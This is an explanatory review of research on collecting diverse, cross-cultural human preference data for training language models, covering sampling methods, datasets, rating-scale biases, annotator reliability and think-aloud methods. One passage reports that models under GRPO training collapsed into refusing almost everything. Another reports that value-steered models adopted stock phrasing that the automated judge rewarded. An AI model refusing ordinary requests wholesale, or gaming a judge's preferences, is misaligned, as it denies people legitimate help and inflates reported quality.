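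The most likely cause of less varied responses is post-training, which covers RLHF and the other stages after a model has learned to predict text. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that researchers have most consistently identified it as the main cause. This could create a loop in which training on comparisons makes an agent's responses less varied, and people then compare those responses in the next round.

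### Negatively correlated sampling

Models can write traditional replies but seldom do unless asked. Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to find them, as the calculation with 23 responses shows. Asking a model to produce the right mix over many separate attempts may not work. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes studies in which models could state a set of probabilities correctly but could not follow them when choosing answers.

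Zhang and colleagues instead use negatively correlated sampling, which generates the candidates together so that including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. Their version needs only one request, which tells the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" and to mark where each begins. The model writes each response with the earlier ones already in its input, and a near-copy would go against the instruction. Software then splits the text at the markers, and the annotator sees four separate responses as usual.

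For the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent replies from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote the replies together, one said that the user might need a break, and another suggested working on the task for just five minutes. With these replies, an annotator who values rest could choose differently from one who values discipline.

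On average across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither value. Coverage of secular-rational and self-expression values did not fall.

Zhang and colleagues were right to check which values appeared instead of relying on a similarity score. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, the responses became less similar, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

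### Training on different sets of candidates

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether wider coverage changes what an agent can learn. For each opening message from PRISM, they prepared three sets of candidate responses. The first set came from independent sampling of a single Llama model, the second contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third came from negatively correlated sampling of the same Llama model. For each of the four values, GPT-4o chose the candidate that expressed it most strongly. The researchers then used these choices to steer two Llama models towards that value.

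They tried four training methods:

- Prompt steering shows the model ten earlier choices as examples and leaves the model itself unchanged.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen responses.
- DPO trains it on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that has the model answer a prompt several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

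GPT-4o also graded the results. The win rate is how often it found the steered model's response closer to the target value than the original model's, so 50% means no change. These are the win rates for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning and DPO:

| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
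| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model that wrote its candidates together was more useful than 21 models that wrote theirs separately. Zhang and colleagues summarise that fine-tuning raised the models' results from near chance to about 70–90%, though the larger model reached only about 55% for secular-rational values with two of the methods. Prompt steering usually produced smaller gains. With survival values as the target, it left the smaller model at 43%, slightly further from the target than the original model.

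The DPO results are easier to interpret than the GRPO results. During GRPO, models trained on independent candidates tended to collapse into refusals, and at the weakest settings some answered "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers often used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which by itself would keep win rates closer to 50%. All three columns in the table show results with the same penalty.

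GPT-4o, rather than people, labelled the preferences in these experiments. It used the same rule for all three datasets, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large difference between them in the main comparison. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the choice of candidates limits what training can achieve.

These results are weaker evidence about how well training would work with real annotators. GPT-4o judged each set on a single value, while a person also cares about accuracy, length and tone, and may want religion in a reply about grief but not in one about gardening. Using the same judge for labelling and grading also rewards any wording that GPT-4o associates with a value. Several models steered towards secular-rational values began their answers about organic food with "From a scientific perspective" or similar wording, and one called it a myth that organic food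 is healthier. GPT-4o may well count such answers as wins, but many secular readers would find them grating.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. 66% of the comparisons are not in English. In each comparison, the annotator picks the best of four responses. For the first message of a conversation, Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of the responses together and the fourth in its default way. For later messages, it wrote all four together. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

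At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts, and the typical annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. With many choices from each person, a developer can distinguish consistent disagreement from noise, which was impossible with the pooled choices between the sympathetic and blunt replies. Annotators also wrote reasons for 44% of the comparisons, and some training methods can use these reasons directly.

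The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, far more than the £9 paid in PRISM. They also went through stricter checks. In some, only one response was relevant, and the others were things like a recipe or a joke. The team removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

Even with this budget, Zhang and colleagues could not recruit the sample they wanted. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed live help by video call. In India, 69% of annotators were men. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches their target populations on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it on education. The instructions and the annotators' written reasons also had to be in English, so even the Hindi comparisons come only from people who can write English.

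The shared prompts also avoid many topics on which people's values differ. The researchers used Llama to draft the prompts and told it to leave out politics, physical health, and mental or emotional health, which would probably exclude the grieving user's message. Annotators could raise such topics in their own conversations, but usually no one else judged the responses in those conversations.

### Other countries and values

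Community Alignment includes no country in Africa, East Asia or the Arab world. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the benefits of negatively correlated sampling on only two value dimensions. Their example candidate sets contain other differences, such as work versus rest, but the training experiments don't show whether an agent could learn these differences.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla et al., 2026) covers more countries by using existing survey answers instead of annotators. In the Integrated Values Survey, interviewers questioned representative samples in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues gave a language model the answers that each of 100 respondents in each of 20 countries had given on a topic. The model then wrote a chatbot prompt and two replies, one that fits the person's answers and one that takes a contrasting position. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, all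 in English. The replies in each pair should express different values, because the model wrote them to contrast.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate Llama model on PLURAL for each of five countries and compared its answers with a published profile of the country's culture. The training reduced the average error by 16% for Japan and 28% for India. Training on Community Alignment instead gave moderate gains for India and none for Brazil. Indian evaluators who compared the two versions found the PLURAL-trained model's reply more typical of their country 62% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

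This is a poor test of whether Community Alignment captures what people want. A model scores well by matching a national average, and Zhang and colleagues found little difference between national averages on everyday prompts. The evaluators judged which reply was typical of their country, and they may have preferred the other one. PLURAL also assumes that people's answers to a values survey predict which chatbot reply they would choose. The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions separate countries in survey answers but barely did so in choices between replies, so the prediction may often be wrong.

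PLURAL also shows that training can erase differences that exist in the candidate responses. After DPO, the models for different countries kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, compared with 30% after supervised fine-tuning.

### Caricatures and missing options

Asking a model to write responses with different values can produce caricatures. If the only religious reply to the grieving user reads like a sermon, a religious annotator may choose a secular one, and the data will show a preference against religious replies. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told Llama not to start with phrases such as "As a X", but a reply without such a phrase can still be a stereotype. The default reply may have been popular in their survey for this reason, since the model was asked to display particular values in the other replies.

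*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from survey questions. When researchers told a model to answer as a member of a group, such as liberals or Germans, it gave the same answer every time to between 6 and 17 of 193 questions. OpinionGPT, which has a separate module for each group, did this on at most seven questions. Members of a real group disagree on most subjects, so a model that imitates a typical member will leave out the views of many others. But the first model also repeated a single answer on ten questions when it had no group to imitate, so the instruction did not always make this more common. A developer could check for caricature by asking members of a group whether they would ever want the reply meant to suit them.

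Negatively correlated sampling also can't offer people values that the model doesn't generate. Zhang and colleagues compare this to asking someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, to choose between an apple and a banana. As *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes, a single Llama model wrote all the responses in Community Alignment, so anything missing from that model's repertoire is missing from the dataset. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other ways to vary candidates, including verbalized sampling, in which a model lists several responses and estimates how likely each one is. Verbalized sampling is also limited to responses that the model is able to write.

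People can supply some of the missing options. *CommunityBench* (2026) takes its options from Reddit comments. It selects comments that are relevant to a request but unlike each other, with a mix of popularity and emotional tone. However, Reddit's users are themselves a narrow group.

Zhang and colleagues asked people more directly in a small study before their main survey. About 200 people in each of the five countries used Remesh to judge ten sets of responses, and could describe a better reply if none suited them. They also wrote ideal replies to four more prompts. The researchers used the answers only to choose which value dimensions to test, but a developer could add such replies to later candidate sets. Writing a reply takes much longer than clicking on a favourite, so asking for one makes most sense for prompts where many people say none of the options is right.

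## Whether answers mean the same thing across cultures

Suppose annotators in two countries rate the same chatbot replies from 1 to 10, and the average is 8 in one country and 6 in the other. People in the first country may like the replies more, but the gap could also arise if both groups like them equally. One group may give high numbers to everything, or compare the replies with a different local standard. Translation may have changed the question slightly, or a word such as "helpful" may mean different things to the two groups. Survey researchers have studied these problems for decades, but mostly in questionnaires about attitudes and personality, and much less in ratings of AI.

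### Habits in using rating scales

A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question is about. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which researchers call acquiescence. Others favour the ends of a scale, or its middle. According to *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European survey questions about family and gender, acquiescence is higher in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. It is also more common among older and less educated people, so two national samples can differ in style just because one is older. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* gives the example that Americans may choose the ends of a scale more often than Japanese people.

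Harzing, whose own survey covered 26 countries, warns in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) that response bias can seriously threaten comparisons between countries. People also tend to give more extreme answers when a questionnaire is in their native language and more middle answers when it is in English. A study that lets some annotators use their own language and makes others work in English could create a difference between the two groups. Response styles also differ within countries. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* describes differences between ethnic groups in the US that researchers can mistake for real differences in health or attitudes.

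Differences in how people use response scales can change the conclusions of a cross-country survey. A survey of 45 countries found that people reported more intense love in more developed countries, up to a point, after which the trend seemed to reverse. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) reanalysed the data with a model that allowed each country a different tendency to choose extreme answers. The estimated bend in the curve shrank from −0.06 to −0.04 and could no longer be distinguished from zero. The reversal may therefore be an artefact of how people used the scale, though the reanalysis does not prove this.

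Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several corrections, because none is clearly the best. A correction that works for one kind of question may also not work for another. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in response style changed with question format. A developer therefore can't measure a country's response style once, with agree-or-disagree questions, and use the result to correct slider ratings of chatbot replies.

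### Comparison with local standards

People judge themselves against those around them, which can distort comparisons of self-ratings across cultures. Heine, Lehman and colleagues explain this reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* with an example about height. A man of 5 feet 9 inches feels fairly tall in a country where the average man is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 feels a little short where the average is 6 feet, so the shorter man may rate his own height higher. The more two cultures really differ, the more the effect distorts the comparison. Ratings of a chatbot could have the same problem if annotators judge how direct or polite a reply is by the way people around them speak.

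Heine and colleagues tested whether people's answers about collectivism, the tendency to put a group's goals before one's own, depend on whom they compare themselves with. Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but standard questionnaires didn't show this. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed the comparison group. People from different cultural backgrounds also differed more when they lived in the same country than when they lived in different countries, which makes sense if people in the same country share a standard. Some psychologists dispute that East Asians are more collectivistic, and if they are right, the standard questionnaires may have been accurate. Even so, the experiment shows that people's answers depend on the comparison they have in mind.

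The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* challenges the theory using people's ratings of their own social class. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, these ratings should be no higher in rich countries than in poor ones, but in two large international surveys they were much higher. The preprint concludes that people everywhere read the scale in the same absolute way. However, the data also fit a partial effect, because the correlation with national wealth would be just as strong if local comparison halved every difference between countries. The finding may also not extend to ratings of traits like directness, since people know roughly whether their country is rich, but few annotators know how direct people are in other countries.

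Replacing the rating scale with a yes-or-no question probably won't help. *How are personality judgments made* reports the same comparison effects whether people used a seven-point scale, divided up 990 points or chose between two options. Asking which of two replies is more polite is different, because people then judge each reply against the other, and everyone sees the same pair.

### Translation and the meaning of words

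Researchers often check a translated questionnaire by back-translation. One translator puts the questions into the new language, another translates them back without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches plain errors, such as a missing "not", but it is worse at catching problems of tone, because a stiff, literal translation can be translated back into English almost perfectly. For example, if the sympathetic reply to the panicking presenter sounds patronising in Korean, annotators who reject it may be rejecting the translation rather than the reply itself. Heine and colleagues accept that back-translation fixes many problems, but it doesn't fix the reference-group effect, because even a perfect translation of "tall" would still mean taller than the people nearby.

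Two people who speak the same language can also read the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Two annotators could agree that a sympathetic reply is more comforting and a blunt one more practical, yet disagree about which is more helpful. If they disagree only about the word, the developer should ask a clearer question rather than train the agent to treat them differently. It isn't always clear whether the disagreement is only about the word, though, since someone may read "helpful" as "comforting" because they want comfort from a chatbot.

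Some evidence suggests that what people say they value is a poor guide to the text they will like. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the priorities that PRISM participants stated with what they rated highly. Stated priorities matched the qualities people perceived in the replies, but on average had almost no relation to the text features the researchers had chosen to represent those qualities. The features may have been poor stand-ins. However, people's requests about length did match how length affected their ratings, which suggests that concrete requests are easier to interpret than abstract ones.

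"Harmful" is just as ambiguous. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people living in the US each rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Requests involving crime, self-harm or harm to children tended to score higher than those involving psychological or social harm. The raters may have read "harmful" mainly as physically dangerous. If people elsewhere gave more weight to a family's reputation, their ratings would differ even if they saw the same consequences. Again, that could reflect a different reading of the word or a real difference in values.

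### Measurement invariance

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in different groups. A simple model of how someone answers makes the idea more precise:

answer = a + b × preference

Here a is the answer a person would give if their preference were zero, and b is how far the answer moves when the preference grows by one unit. If both groups in the opening example have an average preference of 6 and a b of 1, but a is 2 in the first country and 0 in the second, their averages will be 8 and 6. Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

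- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every group. For example, ratings of accuracy and of clarity both reflect quality in each country.
- Metric invariance means that b is also the same, so a one-point difference between two replies means the same amount everywhere. Researchers can then compare differences within groups.
- Scalar invariance means that a is the same too. Only then does a difference between two countries' averages show a difference in preference.

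Testing any of these requires several questions about the same quality. Researchers can't run such tests on the many feedback datasets that ask only which response is better.

Other checks on international data don't establish invariance. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyses attitudes towards AI in 24 national samples, using 192 separate answers and scores. Restricting the analysis to the 170 with at least 20 valid observations in every country hardly changed the results (the old and new estimates had a correlation of 0.994). As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't show that the questions work the same way in every language, since a badly translated question can still have plenty of answers in every country.

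Researchers test for differential item functioning to find questions that work differently across groups. They match people from two groups who have similar overall scores, then check whether the groups still differ on one question. For example, annotators in two countries might give equally high ratings for accuracy, clarity and kindness, but those in one country might rate the same replies two points lower for "respect". The word may have a different meaning there, or the replies may break a local rule of politeness. The test can't distinguish these explanations, so someone has to ask the annotators. It can also miss a shift that affects every question equally, because the shift changes the overall scores used for matching.

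### Centring, comparisons and anchoring vignettes

In the table below, two annotators rate three replies to the panicking presenter. They rank the replies in the same order, but one uses the whole scale and the other stays near the middle. Centring means subtracting each person's average rating, which is 6 for annotator 1 and 5 for annotator 2.

| Reply | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 1, centred | Annotator 2, centred |
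|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 10 | 6 | +4 | +1 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt | 2 | 4 | −4 | −1 |

Combining the original scores can mislead a developer. If annotator 1 rated only the mixed reply and annotator 2 only the sympathetic one, both replies would get a 6, although both people prefer the sympathetic one. Annotators who use the whole scale also have more influence on the average. If annotator 2 had the opposite preference and gave the replies 4, 5 and 6, the averages would be 7, 5.5 and 4, which follow annotator 1's ranking only because annotator 1 chose more extreme numbers.

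Centring removes the difference between the two annotators' averages. Their standard deviations, which measure spread, are still 4 for annotator 1 and 1 for annotator 2. Dividing each centred score by that annotator's standard deviation turns both sets into +1, 0 and −1, so the two annotators count equally.

This correction also removes real information. Annotator 2 may have used a narrow range because the differences didn't matter much to them. If a Hindi speaker rates a chatbot's replies 4, 3 and 2 because it writes badly in Hindi, centring gives the same result as for someone who rated good English replies 10, 9 and 8. Developers who centre scores by country therefore can't use the centred scores to tell which country the chatbot serves worst. Centring can also create errors when people rate different replies, because someone who saw only poor ones will have a low average even if they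 aren't a harsh rater.

Asking annotators to compare replies avoids the problem of scale use. Both annotators would give identical answers if asked to choose between each pair of replies in the table. In a study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed somewhat better when they compared pairs. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's was 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings.

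But response styles affect comparisons too. In the same study, some annotators never declared a tie, while others declared one more than a quarter of the time. Individual annotators chose option A in anywhere from 53% to 70% of pairs. A comparison also can't show that both replies are unacceptable, and annotators can still interpret "more helpful" differently.

Correcting for how raters use the scale does not remove all disagreement. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), an evaluation of emotional content generated in several languages, three raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. A measure of agreement that penalises such differences gave 0.014, where 0 is the level expected by chance. But the correlations between the raters, which ignore differences in average and spread, were only 0.17 to 0.18, so the raters disagreed about much more than how to use the scale.

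Anchoring vignettes let researchers adjust ratings without assuming that everyone has the same average preference. Every annotator rates the same few example replies along with the replies being studied. Suppose one annotator gives two examples a 2 and a 6, while another gives them a 4 and an 8. If both then give a new reply a 7, the first has placed it above both examples and the second has placed it between them. The researcher compares these positions instead of the raw ratings.

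The method assumes that each person judges the examples and the new replies by the same standard, and that everyone sees the same quality in each example. The second assumption is harder to guarantee across cultures, since a reply meant to be warm may seem intrusive somewhere else. Li and colleagues used a simpler version in PluriHarms, telling annotators that a question about the weather in Seattle should score 0 and a question about trafficking children should score 100. This fixes both ends of the scale, but people can still disagree about what counts as a 50.

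### Answers without settled preferences

All these corrections assume that people have a preference and report it imperfectly. Sometimes they may have none. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this also happens when people rate AI, and they divide annotators' answers into four types:

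- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real opinion, which a developer should discard or count for less.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It contains some information but may change with the wording.
- A measurement artefact results from a failure of the task, such as an annotator misreading the instructions.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, though it may not be fully settled.

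To look for these types in PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical reply from the same model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points.

| Type | Example | One person's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
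| Measurement artefact | A reply that merely repeated the user's message | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection | 63, 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose only cases with large differences, so these numbers don't mean that 57% of PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. Their classification also depends on interpreting every inconsistent rating of generic content as a non-attitude. But PRISM participants saw up to four replies at once, so someone with a real preference might sensibly rate a plain greeting low beside a livelier one and high beside a broken one.

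It is also unclear how common inconsistency is. In the main analysis of PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but in a check on a far larger pool, the rate was 55%. The larger pool may include different replies to the same message, which people have good reason to rate differently.

PluriHarms (Ghafouri and colleagues) tested whether wording changed people's ratings of harm. In three pairs of requests the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of annotators' ratings differed by 15 points or less, but 17% differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request phrased in terms of increasing its power. This annotator may have had no stable view, or may not have known enough about reactors to see that the requests were alike. The whole test had only seven pairs, and one researcher decided the correct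 pattern of answers.

### Repeat tests and choice blindness

The simplest way to check a comparison is to ask the same person to repeat it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people asked a chatbot their own questions and compared its replies, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

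These figures are rough because there were so few people. Some mismatches are also expected even when people have a clear preference. Someone who chose their usual favourite 80% of the time would make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the mismatches were changes to a tie, not reversals. A single choice of this kind is weak evidence of what one person wants, but several repeated choices could still reveal a clear preference.

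Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another. In an earlier experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) ran a similar experiment with AI responses and 50 fluent English speakers from Prolific. Each person compared 20 pairs of responses and explained about half of their choices, each on a new page that showed only the response they had supposedly chosen. Four of these pages actually showed the response they had rejected.

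Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This does not mean that 91% of preferences are meaningless. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant wrote that the response was not their choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Some wrote reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without objecting. Swaps were also harder to spot because the second response was missing. The experiment is better evidence against relying on the reasons people give afterwards, since people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. Wu did not compare cultures, so it is unknown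 whether people in some places would be more willing to object.

Wu also tested how unreliable choices could affect a reward model by reversing some labels in its training data. Reversing a random 10% of them reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer might not notice. Reversing 16% halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses in a small model, while the same drop took 33% in a larger one. The effect also depended heavily on which labels were reversed. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the model lost nearly all its ability to separate good responses from bad ones. People are probably also least consistent on these pairs.

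### Interfaces and training

People's answers also depend on what the task leads them to consider. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the rules of a simple computer game in which a delivery vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short sections of the vehicle's route.

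A person can reasonably prefer the section that earned more points or the section with less regret, meaning that its moves came closer to the best possible ones. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may score well on points but badly on regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some participants the points for each section and others the regret, without telling them to use either number. With about 40 people in each group, choices shifted towards the number they saw. Training people to calculate points or regret also shifted their choices, although those groups had only ten people each. In a different game, with a spaceship, people trained on points still relied on them, but training on regret no longer had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that regret was tiring to calculate.

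Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Nine people who answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" relied slightly more on points than people who answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path showed better decision-making had no statistically significant effect.

Such training can be useful because a learning algorithm has to assume that people choose by some rule. In most of the experiments, agents learned better behaviour when people followed that rule, but training people to use points made learning worse. The same approach could make annotators in different countries more consistent with one another. However, if a developer teaches everyone that "helpful" means "informative", annotators who wanted comfort will have no way to express it, and the ratings will agree because the developer chose the definition. Differences in training could also make two countries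 look different, as may have happened with the two labelling firms in HelpSteer3-Preference.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

One way to handle unreliable ratings is to remove the annotators who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests and moves average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Their appendix suggests that the average moves less than this. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

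To test how annotator consistency affects verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Using only consistent annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only inconsistent ones changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two.

Their measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests ranging from harmless to dangerous. Someone who rates everything about self-harm as very harmful will look consistent, while someone who distinguishes a request for support from a request for a method will look inconsistent. Filtering on this measure could remove some of the most careful annotators, and this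 flaw might explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

Filtering could also remove more people from some cultures than from others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, race, politics and similar traits barely predicted inconsistency, but their main analysis covered 97 people in the US, so it can't show what would happen in a worldwide study. People working in a second language may miss that two phrases mean the same thing, and so answer inconsistently. Response styles could also affect who is removed. Suppose the two annotators from the earlier table now use a 100-point scale, and each changes their mind by one place in the ranking. The one who uses the whole scale might move a rating by 40 points and the other by 10. A rule that flags changes of 15 points or more would remove only the first person, so cultures where people favour extreme answers would lose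 more annotators.

If a filter removes 10% of an 800-person majority and 30% of a 200-person minority, the minority's share falls from 20% to about 16%. Weighting can restore the share, but not the views of the 60 minority members removed. Recruiting replacements from the same group may not recover those views either. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, for example, reached its planned number of participants after attention and quality checks. If checks like these mostly remove people who are unused to online surveys, the final sample will be the right size but include too few of those people.

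Keeping every answer isn't a good solution either, because some people click at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of the items, with 20 or more others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A developer can compare the changes in each person's repeated ratings with that person's own spread of ratings, to avoid penalising people for using the whole scale. Unreliable answers can be given less weight instead of being deleted. The developer should also report how many people each check removes by country and language, and compare the results with and without those people. These checks won't detect a group that consistently interprets "helpful" differently from other groups, because its members' repeated answers will match.

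## Think-aloud protocols and their automation

An annotator who gives a plain greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next may have a good reason, but the ratings don't show it. If a developer asks afterwards, the annotator may invent a reason, as Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed. The developer can instead ask the annotator to voice their thoughts while deciding. A record of what a person says while doing a task this way is called a think-aloud protocol. Psychologists first used the method to study problem-solving, and software designers have used it since the early 1980s to find out where people get stuck.

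### From instruction to coded transcript

In a think-aloud protocol, the researcher asks participants to say whatever goes through their mind as they work, often after a practice task. In *Think-aloud interviews* (2019), a study of how students reason about statistics, students began by reading each question aloud. The interviewer then gave no feedback or clarification and spoke only to remind a student to keep thinking aloud. A neutral prompt like "keep talking" doesn't suggest what to say, whereas a participant who is asked "Why did you pick that one?" may give an explanation they didn't have in mind while working.

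In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recorded ten students solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. A researcher prompted anyone who was silent for more than five seconds. Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, transcribed the recordings, and the researchers combined everything a student said between two on-screen actions into one utterance, for a total of 401.

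The next step is coding, which means labelling each utterance by a fixed scheme. The chemistry study had four labels: processing information, planning, carrying out a plan and noticing an error. Two coders first labelled the same 162 utterances and measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if the coders agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree. It is more informative than the percentage of agreement when a label is rare. Two coders who each label a random 10% of utterances "planning" will agree 82% of the time, so 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5. The chemistry coders reached kappas between 0.77 and 1.00 on the four labels, then divided up the remaining utterances.

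At least 41% of the utterances received none of the four labels. This is normal, since a scheme only counts what its designers were looking for. For example, a scheme for chatbot feedback with labels for accuracy and tone, but none for respect towards elders, would leave every remark about respect uncounted.

Some students "gamed" the software by guessing rapidly or asking for hints until it gave them the answer. While gaming, students often spoke at greater length and were more likely to be processing information and noticing errors, though they planned less. The click records alone might have suggested a lack of effort. The study had only ten students, so its findings about how people game such software are tentative, but it does show that speech can change how researchers interpret clicks.

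### Two reasons for one choice

Suppose two annotators compare the replies to the panicking presenter, and both choose the sympathetic one. This is what they might say as they read:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On the sympathetic reply | "Oh, that's kind. I'd feel a bit calmer already." | "Yes, yes, sorry to hear it... one run-through, then rest. I could do that." |
| On the blunt reply | "Ouch. I'd close the window." | "Practise your slides. How many times, though?" |
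| Choice | Sympathetic | Sympathetic |
| Code | Warmth | Specific advice |

A dataset of comparisons would record these as two identical votes, but the transcripts suggest that the first annotator wants comfort and the second wants a plan. If a third reply bluntly recommended one run-through and some rest, annotator 1 would probably still choose the sympathetic reply, while annotator 2 might like the new one just as much. A reward model that had learned from the two votes that people want sympathy would underrate the new reply for annotator 2. The developer can check this interpretation of the transcripts by showing both annotators the third reply, which takes one more comparison each.

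No published study seems to have had annotators think aloud while judging AI responses. The nearest equivalent, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker et al., 2025), tracked mouse movements to see what annotators read before choosing between two responses. Annotators re-read a response in about half of the comparisons, most often the one they went on to choose, and rarely returned to the prompt. They agreed with one another more on comparisons that involved re-reading, and less on those that took a long time to read. Mouse tracking is cheap and doesn't interrupt annotators. It can show that an annotator went back to a piece of advice, but not whether they found it useful or odd.

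### Which reports to trust

The standard theory of the method comes from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argue that people can reliably report whatever they are paying attention to at that moment, because it is in short-term memory. They distinguish three levels of report:

- At level 1, people say thoughts that are already in words, such as the steps of a sum.
- At level 2, they put an image or another wordless thought into words. This takes some effort but adds no new thoughts.
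- At level 3, they select thoughts of a particular kind or work out something they weren't attending to, such as the reason for a habit.

According to the theory, reports at levels 1 and 2 don't change how people think, but reports at level 3 can. Ericsson and Simon's best evidence comes from simple tasks. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had just said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

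Even trustworthy think-aloud reports are incomplete. People tend to stop talking when a task becomes difficult, and they can't report steps that practice has made automatic. An annotator who has judged thousands of replies may therefore say little about how they judge them. If an annotator never mentions tone, the developer can't conclude that tone didn't affect their judgment.

Ericsson and Simon also describe a 1972 creativity test in which people produced different numbers and kinds of ideas when writing than when speaking. Writing seemed to make people evaluate and censor their ideas. Annotators might also say things aloud that they would delete from a typed comment, at least if they are comfortable talking to a recorder.

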